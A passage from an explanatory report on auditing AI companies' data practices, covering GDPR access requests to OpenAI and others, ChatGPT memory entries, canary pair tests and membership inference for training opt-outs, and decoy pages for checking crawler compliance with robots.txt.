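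This does not show that any export was complete, because the researchers had no independent record of what each person had typed. The study also provides little evidence about how OpenAI handles formal GDPR requests. Although it describes the donations as an exercise of the GDPR right of access, 149 of the 300 participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR rarely protects them. They probably used the same standard export as the Europeans.

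Auditors who collect real people's exports become responsible for sensitive data. In these files, health was the most common topic (10.1% of conversations), followed by finance (9.4%). The researchers did not collect the file with names and phone numbers, but conversations can still identify people. They have promised to delete the dataset within three years of finishing the project.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data donated by 80 of these people to study ChatGPT's memory. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it sends the text to an internal tool called "bio", and the conversation file records the exchange. The team found the entries indirectly, by searching for the tool's confirmations and tracing each one back to the saved note and the user's message that had prompted it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations. Fifteen of the 80 people had none.

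The team's use of this indirect method suggests that the export did not include a plain list of memories, though the paper does not say so outright. The method recovers what ChatGPT wrote to memory over time. Users or ChatGPT may have later changed or deleted some entries, so the 2,050 recovered may not match what OpenAI still held when people requested their data.

Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The team identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". About half of the people with memories mainly used other languages, so if the search covered only English, the true share is higher. Even so, most of these people probably did not know everything ChatGPT had noted about them.

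About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unless asked. The 28% is a rough figure because an AI model labeled the notes and agreed with the human checkers only 74% of the time.

Most of ChatGPT's memory entries restated what the user had written, but some were inferences. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. An AI model that compared the entries with each user's history classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. A copy of someone's conversations would not reveal these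 inferences unless it also included the memory entries.

### Scoring a reply against planted items

An auditor can measure how much a company leaves out by planting items in an account, requesting the data and counting what comes back. The tester should live in the EU if the letter relies on Article 15. The procedure has five steps:

1. Plant items of several kinds: facts in conversations, uploaded files, feedback clicks and facts that the chatbot is likely to save to memory.
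2. Confirm that each item reached the company, by reopening the chat history and the memory page and saving what they display.
3. Request the export and save the file.
4. Send a letter asking for everything the export left out.
5. Mark each planted item as returned or missing, and report the share returned in each category.

Memory needs the most care in the second step because the chatbot selects what to save. At the 31% rate that Jarin and colleagues measured for Claude, an auditor would need to plant about 26 facts to get eight confirmed memory entries. Facts that were never saved to memory do not count as missing from the company's response.

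The letter should list the categories in the table above and ask the company to write "none" where it holds nothing, since silence is ambiguous. It should not mention the planted items, because that would help the company find them and the letter itself would become a new record of them. The auditor can then classify the response on each category as data supplied, "none", refused with a reason, or ignored. This classification is all the auditor can report on categories that are hard to plant without breaking the company's rules, such as safety scores. A volunteer who has received a misuse warning is better placed to test these categories, because they know that the company flagged something.

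Suppose an auditor plants 40 items and gets 31 back:

| Category | Planted | In the export | Added after the letter | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in conversations | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Uploaded files | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback clicks | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory entries | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 1 | 9 |

The company returned 31 of the 40 planted items (78%), but this score depends on the mix of items. It returned one of the eight memory entries (13%) and 30 of the 32 other items (94%). At the same rates, it would have scored about 53% on a test with 20 memory entries and 20 other items. The scores for each category are therefore much more informative than the total.

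The omissions are also too concentrated to be a coincidence. If nine omissions fell at random among the 40 items, the probability that at least seven of them would be memory entries is

[C(8,7) × C(32,2) + C(8,8) × C(32,1)] / C(40,9) = 4,000 / 273,438,880,

or about one in 68,000. (C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.) The company's process for this account almost certainly treats memory differently from everything else. Since a single fault could have caused all seven omissions, the auditor would need to repeat the test on other accounts to learn how many users are affected.

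The auditor should settle a few scoring rules before the company replies. It may return a conversation that mentions a fact but leave out the memory entry that records it, so the auditor should count records rather than facts. The company may also supply an item in a form few people could read. ChatGPT's memory entries, for instance, were mixed in with technical messages in a large file. The GDPR requires companies to communicate intelligibly, so it seems fair to mark such items as returned but hard to find.

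### Data the auditor never knew existed

If a company's reply omits an item the auditor planted, that is good evidence the reply is incomplete, provided the auditor confirmed that the company received the item and the company had not lawfully erased it since. Getting every planted item back is weaker evidence that the reply is complete. Planted items are not a random sample of the company's records, because an auditor can plant only what a user can type, upload or click, so the share of them returned is not a reliable estimate of the share of all records returned. For example, if the company also keeps an estimate of the user's age and leaves it out of the reply, the test would not reveal the omission, however many items the auditor planted.

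Privacy policies and court records can also suggest what to ask for. The policies list categories of data, such as the safety scores that Anthropic keeps, and court records are sometimes more specific. In July 2025, for example, a court order required OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT chats. A European who deleted a chat that month and filed an access request in August could reasonably have expected the reply to mention the stored copy, even though the chat was gone from the account. An omission would have suggested that the reply was incomplete.

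Comparing several people's replies can also reveal gaps. If one volunteer receives a file of inferred interests and others on the same plan do not, the auditor has reason to ask the company whether it holds the same file on them. But this won't reveal a file that the company leaves out of every reply and never mentions publicly.

### Asking again after a deletion

An auditor can use the same account to test deletion by comparing copies of its data from before and after. In the example, the first copy contains all 16 conversation facts, each in its own chat. The auditor deletes eight randomly chosen chats, keeps the other eight for comparison, and requests a second copy after about six weeks, when ChatGPT's erasure period has passed.

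If the eight deleted chats are gone and the other eight remain, the deletion almost certainly caused the difference. An unrelated process that removed eight of the 16 chats at random would have a 1 in 12,870 chance of removing exactly those eight. The result applies only to the records the company searches when it answers access requests.

The test works poorly for the memory entries. The first copy contained only one of the eight, so the absence of the other seven from the second copy would not be evidence of deletion. The auditor can instead check the memory page and question the chatbot about the planted facts, as Jarin and colleagues did. If a chat is gone but the memory entry drawn from it remains, the company has deleted the chat as asked but kept information from it. Feedback can also lawfully remain after a chat is deleted, depending on the company's policy.

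The second copy should also contain something new, the auditor's own letters. OpenAI's 2023 reply to Olejnik listed communication with its support department among the data he could obtain. The auditor knows exactly what the letters contain, so they serve as additional planted items without extra work. If they are missing, the second copy is incomplete, and the auditor should be slower to conclude that the deleted chats are gone.

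### What came back when people wrote letters

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study in 2025 or 2026 that sends access requests to a range of AI companies and scores the replies, as researchers have done with data brokers and apps. Such a study may exist, but the best-known evidence comes from individuals who wrote to a company and documented the result.

Olejnik wrote to OpenAI on March 27, 2023, after ChatGPT produced a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers. He asked for a correction and for all the data OpenAI had on him, both as a user and from external sources. According to Gawronski, OpenAI first treated the request as fulfilled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On April 18, OpenAI wrote that it could not change the statement, offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and attached a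 document labeled as a response to an access request.

That document arrived after 22 days, within the GDPR's one-month limit, and had a section on nearly every point in Article 15. It also explained how Olejnik could get copies of his account details, billing information, IP address, chat history, uploads, support messages and forum activity. An auditor who only counted replies or checked for the right headings would have recorded a success.

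Gawronski argues that the contents fell short in three ways:

- **Training data.** OpenAI acknowledged that its training data included personal data but did not confirm whether it had processed Olejnik's, and it supplied no copy.
- **Recipients.** It named only general categories. When Olejnik asked again, it sent him a list of subcontractors.
- **Sources.** It said only that it used publicly available sources, such as the internet, and third parties it had vetted.

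The argument about recipients is slightly overstated, since subcontractors can count as recipients under the GDPR. But a general list of subcontractors does not show which of them received Olejnik's data. The point about sources seems stronger, because the law requires "any available information", and one sentence that could apply to anyone on the internet hardly meets that requirement.

The correspondence also shows why auditors should ask companies about odd replies before scoring them. In May, OpenAI wrote that it "does process any personal data using automated decisions" with significant effects, and then that the rules on such decisions did not apply to it. Gawronski calls this contradictory, but OpenAI seems to have left out a "not", and it later corrected the statement. Its last reply came on June 7, 72 days after the request. Olejnik writes in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human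 dignity* that he never got a comprehensible answer about what data OpenAI held on him and how it had obtained that data. These accounts come from one side of the dispute, though the complaint quotes OpenAI's emails at length.

Gawronski filed the complaint on August 29, 2023, with UODO, Poland's data protection authority, which opened proceedings that September. In November, the firm added a list of questions for the authority to put to OpenAI, including how it had set up its handling of access requests (GP Partners' *OpenAI GDPR Complaint supplement*). In May 2025, the authority's president said in an interview that a decision would come within weeks (Newman 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision appears to have become public since. The summary of 2025 in UODO's *Report on the activities of the President* (2026) does not mention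 the case, but it discusses few individual cases. It reports that the authority received 12,827 complaints that year and issued 2,020 decisions on individual complaints, which is a possible reason for the delay.

noyb's case began with a request to OpenAI in December 2023. The person behind it was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who confirmed this to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had produced a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not prevent this, and it did not disclose what data the date was based on or where that data came from.

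noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a public log of the case, shows how slowly it moved. noyb complained to the Austrian authority on April 29, 2024. The authority tried to mediate, and on June 22 OpenAI sent Schrems another reply, which noyb recorded as one that "still seems to be not complete". By then, at least five months had passed since the request, while the GDPR allows three at most. The log does not say what was missing, so outsiders cannot score the reply themselves.

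A dispute over which country was responsible took up much of the next few months. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is Ireland's. noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the rule. Gawronski had made a similar request in Poland, arguing that OpenAI's American company made the real decisions. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit on January 20, 2025. noyb's log still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after filing. An auditor who relies on a regulator to decide whether a reply was complete should expect to wait years.

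Olejnik and Schrems received replies, but a request to the companion app Replika had produced no data after 135 days. For *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare Replika's privacy policy with the data it held on one of the researchers, who asked for a copy on March 28, 2024. The company forwarded the request to the relevant department on April 2. The data had not arrived by August 10, so the team had to drop that part of the study.

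### Does a company hold what its model makes up?

The wrong date of birth that a chatbot gave for Schrems may not have existed anywhere until someone asked for it. The company may therefore have no entry to look up, show him and correct, as a shop would if it had the wrong birthday on file.

OpenAI relied on this difference in its emails to Olejnik. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which may not be the accurate one, and that the company could not change the statement he had flagged. It also said that it does not use training data to identify people or remember information about them. On this view, OpenAI has no stored biography of Olejnik to disclose or correct, and can at most filter his name from the output.

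The complaints concern what OpenAI does with people's data, whether or not it keeps a file on them. Gawronski argues that OpenAI gives out personal data whenever ChatGPT answers a question about Olejnik, so it must make sure the data is accurate. Gawronski also argues that OpenAI must have copied the text it trained on, and that this use of personal data gives people a right to see what it copied about them. noyb made a similar argument about accuracy for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his sons. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his hometown. These details make it hard to dismiss the story as text that merely happened to contain his name.

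The complainants seem to have the better argument on accuracy, since the GDPR covers any automated use of personal data, and giving a false claim about a named man to anyone who asks appears to be such a use. The question of access is harder, because a model's possible answers about someone are endless and change with the wording of the question. If the right of access covered them all, no company could ever give a complete reply.

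OpenAI's argument about prediction does not apply to text it has stored. A training corpus could contain web pages that name Olejnik, and other users' chat logs could contain false biographies that ChatGPT wrote about him. A company can search both, at least for a rare name. It may have good reasons to withhold some results, such as other users' privacy or a name shared by thousands of people. A company that relies on these reasons should state them instead of saying that it cannot correct its model. Whether the model's weights contain personal data is a separate dispute.

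An auditor can partly test the claim about stored text. Someone without an account can find pages that name them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers have used for training, and ask the company whether it holds those pages. The auditor can then check the reply against known pages, though these are a weaker test than planted chats because the company may have filtered them out before training. If the company confirms that it holds some of them, the auditor learns something that OpenAI's general answer to Olejnik did not reveal. If it replies that it holds nothing, the auditor cannot tell whether it searched.

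Auditors should leave facts that a model generates out of the score for planted items. They can list these facts separately, with the question that produced each one and the company's explanation, and mark their status as disputed until a regulator or court decides.

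## Testing training opt-outs

Users can opt out of AI training in their account settings, and website owners can do so by publishing a signal for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for companies. If a crawler ignores the signal, its visit is recorded on the website owner's server. Outsiders have no such record when a company ignores an account setting, because the company already has the text and only needs to copy it from its chat logs into a training corpus. They therefore have to look for evidence of a breach in the company's next model.

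### The canary pair test

An auditor can plant a canary, a unique, made-up piece of text, in an opted-out account and check later whether a new model has learned it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these along a string gives the probability of the whole string. Training on a string raises its probability. But a model also finds some strings likelier than others when it has seen neither, so a high probability proves nothing by itself. The auditor therefore compares each canary with a twin that they could equally well have planted:

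1. Create *K* pairs of random strings with the same recipe, such as "Orvandel 58213907" and "Orvandel 20461835".
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to choose which string to plant.
3. Type the chosen strings into opted-out accounts during ordinary conversations. Keep the other strings offline.
4. When the company releases a new model, compare the probabilities of the two strings in each pair. Count a win if the planted string is likelier, and settle ties with another coin flip.

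Suppose the company did not train on the planted strings. The model may still prefer one string in a pair, but the coin was equally likely to pick either, and nothing about the model depends on how it landed. Each pair is therefore a win with probability exactly 1/2, independently of the others. The number of wins *W* follows a Binomial(*K*, 1/2) distribution, so

P(*W* ≥ *w*) = [C(*K*, *w*) + C(*K*, *w* + 1) + … + C(*K*, *K*)] / 2ᴷ.

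With 100 pairs, the auditor should expect 50 wins, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Sixty-two wins would be 2.4 standard deviations above that, and the formula gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0105. A company that kept its promise would produce a result at least this high about once in a hundred tests. The one-sided value is appropriate because training on a string should make it more likely.

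The auditor can do the calculation without knowing anything about the model, its training method or the rest of its data, but the planted strings must not reach the model by another route. The auditor should ask the questions from a fresh account with web search switched off, since the chatbot's memory of the original account could reveal a canary even if the model was never trained on it. The auditor should also avoid the feedback buttons, because clicking one can override the opt-out. Testing sends both strings in each pair to the company, so setting aside a new batch of pairs for each model release is safest.

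How many pairs the auditor needs depends on the win rate *q* that training would produce. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

*K* ≈ [(0.82 + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − ½)]².

This comes to about 37 pairs if training makes the planted string win 70% of the time, 150 pairs at 60%, and over 600 at 55%.

### Why ordinary membership inference is weak proof

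A much simpler test would be to take a real message and check whether the model assigns it a suspiciously high probability. This is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic version and showed that it could work on commercially trained classifiers with black-box access, meaning only the ability to send inputs and see outputs.

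It is hard to decide which model behavior counts as suspicious. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser has to show a low false-positive rate, meaning a low chance of accusing a company that never used the text. Measuring that rate would mean training the same model without the text and seeing how it behaves. Nobody outside the company can do that for ChatGPT, so researchers use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find flaws in each of them.

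To test whether a model was trained on opted-out text, an auditor can compare that text with text written after the model's training data ends. But the model may assign newer text a lower probability simply because it covers newer events. Companies' stated cutoff dates are also unreliable, since a company may update a model without changing the date. An auditor could instead use the author's unpublished drafts for comparison, but these can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could as easily have published a book about Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because the published book influenced other text on the web, including Wikipedia.

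Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag items that merely resemble training data. They describe how an auditor might tell a judge that a company had used someone's records, and the company could rebut the claim by showing that the same test also flags similar records it had never held.

The best recent measurement of this effect is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, but swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They then compared their model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps. Adding scientific papers raised the likelihood the model assigned both to those papers and to similar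 papers that were not in its training data. The rise for papers outside the training data (0.042 on the study's log-likelihood scale) was larger than the extra gain from being in it (0.023). An auditor who checked only whether a paper's likelihood was higher under the new model than the old one would have wrongly accused the company of training on papers it had not used.

Planted random text avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that if someone picks a string at random from *N* candidates, and the model has not trained on it, the chance that the string ranks among the model's *k* most likely candidates is at most *k*/*N*. This holds for any model because at most *k* strings can rank in the top *k*, and the random pick is equally likely to be any of the *N* candidates. In the pair test, *N* is 2 and *k* is 1, so the bound is the coin-flip probability of 1/2.

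An auditor can also withhold more than one string for each canary. If a canary ranks in the top ten against 999 withheld strings, that canary alone gives a p-value of at most 0.01. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the idea to code. A programmer writes several equivalent versions of each file, publishes one at random, and later adds up the ranks that a model gives to the published versions.

### How faint a trace training leaves

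The coin flip keeps false accusations rare, but the test can still miss text that a company used in training. To measure how often this happens, researchers have planted text in training runs they control or studied open models whose training data is public.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes that authors add the same random string to many of their documents and compare it with random strings they never used. To see whether this would work at scale, the researchers studied BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose training data happened to contain many hashes, which are long codes that look random. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from mapmakers, who drew fictitious streets to catch copiers. The researchers hid invented passages in books and trained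 a model on them. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts instead, such as that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina.

| Study | Model | What the model trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | Hashes already in its data | Reliably detectable from about 90 occurrences, though one long hash needed only 12 |
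| Meeus and colleagues | CroissantLLM, 1.3 billion | Invented passages of up to 100 tokens | Undetectable after 100 repetitions; 100-token passages moderately detectable after 1,000 |
| Cui and colleagues | OLMo, 7 billion | 1,000 different documents about one invented dish | Right answers to 76.5% of questions about the dish |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1 billion | Real documents, inserted once | 3.8% identified, with 1% false positives |

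The "moderately detectable" result of Meeus and colleagues corresponds to an AUC of 0.748, meaning that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one 74.8% of the time. This is roughly the win rate in a pair test. At that rate, an auditor would need only about 23 pairs, but would have to repeat each planted string 1,000 times.

Detection is much harder when a model has seen a document only once. Banaei and colleagues identified 3.8% of such documents using a comparison model that differed only in the swapped documents, which no outsider could have. Without a comparison model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. If that carried over to canaries, the test would pick the planted string in at most 57% of pairs, and the auditor would need over 300 pairs. Detection improved quickly with repetition, and most documents became identifiable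 after four to eight exposures.

An earlier model from the same company can help because the auditor can measure how much each string's probability rose between versions. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detection with the ideal comparison model, and 14 did so with a model trained on the same data in a different order. The test needed 87 pairs with the version released just before the final training stage, which is the closest of the three to what an outsider might have.

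These results favor repeating a few canaries many times over planting many canaries once. Typing 100 canaries 90 times each would take 9,000 messages, while a single canary takes only 90 and can still give a p-value of 0.01 or less when ranked against 999 withheld strings. But if the company ignores only some users' opt-outs, a single canary could easily miss the affected accounts. Using a few dozen canaries, each spread over several accounts, is probably a reasonable compromise.

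Even so, 90 messages are a tiny share of what a popular chatbot receives. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) criticizes an earlier auditing method for assuming that users can mark 1% to 10% of the training data, which one contributor can rarely do. Wei and colleagues found that a watermark weakened as they added other training data, but not if they also made the model larger. It is therefore hard to predict from small experiments how many repetitions a commercial model would need.

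### What companies do to chats before and during training

Companies clean their data before training, which can remove canaries. Deduplication deletes repeated text, which is a problem for audits that rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues ran common filters over three kinds of planted text. A filter for exact repeats removed about half of the identical English passages but missed ten-character random strings, which were too short for it. A filter designed to find watermarks caught both. The third kind, 25 differently worded documents about Heritage Pie, passed every filter because they shared a fact but few phrases.

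*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests a similar remedy, using traps that differ slightly from one another. It notes that filters for text quality could remove traps too. Chat data may also pass through filters for personal information, which might remove anything resembling a phone number or password.

Invented facts therefore seem to suit chats better than strings of digits do, and the coin flip works just as well for them. The auditor invents a dish, draws two countries at random, flips a coin to decide which one the dish comes from, and mentions the dish in differently worded conversations. If the dish is a pie, the model may associate it more with France than with Argentina, but the coin makes this bias as likely to favor the planted country as the other one.

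What the company trains the model to predict matters even more. In supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer like an assistant, companies commonly score the model only on its replies, so it sees the user's messages as context but isn't trained to predict them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested how this affects canaries. The researchers added four-digit codes to bank customers' questions, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on those questions, and then asked it to recall the codes.

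When the customer's message contained the code and the reply repeated it, the model learned only to copy it. After 64 appearances, the median code ranked no better than about 4,350th among the 10,000 possible codes, where chance would give about 5,000th. When only the reply contained the code, the median code ranked first after 16 appearances.

A chatbot can't reply with an auditor's secret unless the auditor types it first, and a secret the auditor has typed leaves almost no trace in fine-tuning. Auditors might get around this by typing a code in binary and asking the chatbot to convert it to ordinary digits. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes shown only in binary left a stronger trace than codes shown plainly, though a weaker one than hidden codes. No one appears to have tried this on a commercial chatbot. The problem disappears if a company instead adds whole chats to pretraining,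 the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict all kinds of text, because the model then trains directly on the user's words. Outsiders usually don't know whether a company uses chats for fine-tuning or pretraining.

A canary's rank also depends on when it appears in training. In another of their experiments, a code that appeared eight times near the end of fine-tuning ranked around 90th, while one that appeared eight times near the start ranked around 1,040th. The order reversed when the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) that shrank over time. An auditor can't control when the company trains on a canary.

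Companies also use conversations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This tends to change a model's style rather than teach it facts. *Behavioral Canaries*, by three Google researchers (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), describes a test for this case. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives high ratings to answers that include an unusual stylistic feature, such as a particular sequence of emojis. If the company trains on the documents as well as the questions and ratings, the model should later be slightly more likely to produce that feature when it sees the marker.

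In simulations on 50 models that had trained on the documents and 50 that had not, the test caught 67% of violations with 10% false positives. The auditor's conversations made up 1% of the training data, a share that Chen and colleagues estimate equals 100 to 1,000 conversations after the company's filtering. That share may be realistic for reinforcement learning, where datasets are small, but it would be much smaller at a company that collects millions of ratings.

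The method has two other limits outside a simulation. Chen and colleagues set the false-positive rate using models they knew had followed the rules, which an outside auditor doesn't have. Choosing the rewarded flourish at random from a longer list would help, because the auditor could then compare it with the flourishes left out. The second limit, which is harder to avoid, is that the test needs ratings, and on several chatbots rating an opted-out conversation allows the company to train on it. The test is therefore better suited to business products, where a company promises not to train on customers' documents, than to consumer opt-outs.

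### Why a clean result needs a positive control

A result of 50 wins in 100 pairs could mean that the company honored the opt-out. But the result would look the same if a filter had deleted the canaries, if training had left too faint a trace to detect, if the company had not yet trained on that month's chats, or if it trained on only a small sample of them.

The auditor can separate the first explanation from the others with a positive control, a second set of canaries planted in accounts that allow training. These canaries should be made with the same recipe, repeated as often and typed in the same weeks, so that the accounts differ only in the training setting. If they win well over half their pairs, the test can detect training on chats. If they don't, a clean result in the opted-out accounts is not evidence that the company honored the opt-out.

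Suppose the planted strings win 85 of 100 pairs in the accounts that allow training and 51 of 100 in the opted-out accounts. If the company ignored a share *s* of opt-outs and trained on those chats like any others, the opted-out accounts would win about 50 + 35*s* pairs. At 95% confidence, the true win rate in the opted-out accounts could be as high as about 59.6%. So *s* could be as high as 9.6/35, or 27%, even if the true win rate in the accounts that allow training is exactly 85%. If those accounts had won only 60 pairs, the company could have ignored up to 96% of opt-outs and the same 51 wins would still be plausible.

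A significant excess of wins in opted-out accounts shows that the planted text reached the training data, even without a positive control, because the coin flips already rule out chance. It does not show whether the company meant to break its promise, made a mistake, or relied on an exception that the auditor overlooked.

No published audit appears to have run this test on a commercial chatbot's opt-out. The closest work in 2025 and 2026 used open models or simulations, and employees of OpenAI and Google did some of it. A small audit would most likely be inconclusive because its control would fail. The companies could run the test much more easily themselves. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes how a developer can include each of many canaries in a training run with 50% probability, then count how often a tester correctly guesses which ones were included.

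### Obstacles that remain

An outsider often can't see the probabilities that the test compares. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces can report these probabilities for the text a model generates, but access varies by company and model version. The model behind the developer interface may also differ from the one in the company's app.

When an auditor can't see a model's probabilities, they can ask it questions instead. Cui and colleagues asked their model each question about Heritage Pie 100 times and compared its answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. In a pair test, the auditor could repeatedly ask a new model whether the dish comes from Argentina or France, swap the order of the options half the time, and record which country it picks more often. This method is less sensitive, because a slight rise in an answer's probability may never change which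 answer the model gives.

Companies don't announce which month's chats went into which model. An auditor therefore has to test every release over perhaps a year or two, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five releases, requiring a p-value below 0.01 each time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm under 5%. For 100 pairs, the auditor needs at least 63 wins to meet that threshold.

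A company could use opted-out conversations without changing the chatbot's weights, for example to compare two versions of a model or to train a separate classifier that detects spam or guesses users' ages. Neither use would make the chatbot more likely to output a canary, so even a perfect pair test would miss both. Whether such uses break a company's promise depends on its wording, and many opt-outs don't mention them. Kochar and colleagues found that only 7 of 29 products documented a way to opt out of analytics or product improvement.

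### Watching crawlers with decoy pages

Website owners usually state their opt-out in robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages that particular crawlers should not visit. For example, it can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, while allowing a search engine's crawler. Compliance was originally voluntary, but the file now has some legal weight in the EU. EU copyright law lets companies mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations.

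An auditor can test a crawler by setting up a website with, say, 100 decoy pages that no human visitor has reason to open. They link to all the pages in the same way and use robots.txt to block a randomly chosen 50. For each request, the server logs the time, the page, the network address and the name the visitor gives. The open pages are the positive control, showing whether the crawler visits the site at all. If it fetches 40 open pages and no blocked ones, it almost certainly obeys robots.txt.

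| What the log contains | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The crawler fetches open pages only | It honors the block |
| It reads robots.txt, then fetches blocked pages | It ignores the block |
| It fetches blocked pages and has not read robots.txt since the block | It may not know about the block, but should have checked |
| It fetches no pages at all | Nothing |
| A visitor with an ordinary browser's name fetches blocked pages in bulk | Someone is evading the block, but the log may not reveal who |

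Crawlers can easily give a false name in a website's server log. An unrelated bot may claim to be GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and an AI company may disguise its own crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some companies publish the network addresses their crawlers use, and an auditor should check the log against those lists before accusing a company of ignoring an opt-out.

Researchers have used server logs to measure whether crawlers comply. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the recent results: crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, many rarely checked robots.txt, and malicious ones posed as crawlers that faced fewer restrictions. These findings cover many kinds of bots, so they aren't failure rates for the big AI companies.

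Server logs also can't show whether a company honors a newer kind of opt-out. Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let a site admit crawlers for search but refuse training, with a line such as "search=yes, ai-train=no". Visiting such a page breaks no rule. The company would violate the opt-out only if it later put the page into a training corpus, so the auditor again has to plant canaries and test the model.

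### Copies that a block does not reach

An AI company's crawler can obey robots.txt while the company still trains on a page that the file blocks. The company may have copied the page before the block, bought it in a licensed dataset, or found it quoted on another site. It may also have taken the page from Common Crawl, a public web archive with its own crawler, CCBot, which a rule blocking OpenAI's GPTBot does not stop.

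Many site owners who opt out by naming crawlers leave others unblocked. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled about 3.4 million websites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026. Among the sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Between 20% and 42% named only one company's crawlers. Hutiri and colleagues add that an author can't realistically opt out every copy of a work, since there are copies on sites other people control.

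Finding a news article's text in a model doesn't prove that a crawler ignored the newspaper's block, because the model may have learned the text from another site that quoted it. Decoy pages provide better evidence because nobody has a reason to quote them. An auditor can put a different random string, called a canary, on each decoy page and use robots.txt to block every crawler, including Common Crawl's CCBot, before the page goes online. If a model later assigns those canaries higher probability than random strings that were never published, some crawler must have fetched the pages despite the block. The server log may show which one, but the company that trained the model could have obtained the text from someone else.

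### Which websites get counted

The choice of websites in an audit of crawlers can also change the measured opt-out rate several-fold. Lawenda found that the share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Studies of popular sites give much higher figures. Lawenda cites one in which 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In Lawenda's own data, sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and 31% of the German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out.

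Lists built from Common Crawl, by contrast, undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl honors robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler, CCBot, rarely appear in its archive. Lawenda measured the error in Slovakia, which publishes its full register of domains. In a random sample of the register, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, which missed about a third of the opt-outs.

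A large share of opt-out signals come from website platforms and hosting companies, which write robots.txt for their customers. Their default settings produced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. The share was highest in the Czech Republic, where most opt-outs come from the online-shop platform Shoptet. Shoptet appears to have added a "no training" line to its shops in August or September 2026. Without that default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8% to about 0.8%. When site owners had to switch on the setting themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites used it.

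Thousands of Shoptet shops use the same file, so a crawler will either pass or fail on all of them. In a compliance audit, they are therefore closer to one test case than to thousands. The auditor should group sites by who wrote the file, report the results for each group, and include enough files that owners wrote themselves. A company might also argue that it isn't bound by a platform's default because the default doesn't express the owner's decision. According to Lawenda, that question is legally open.

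## Testing whether a model still holds deleted data

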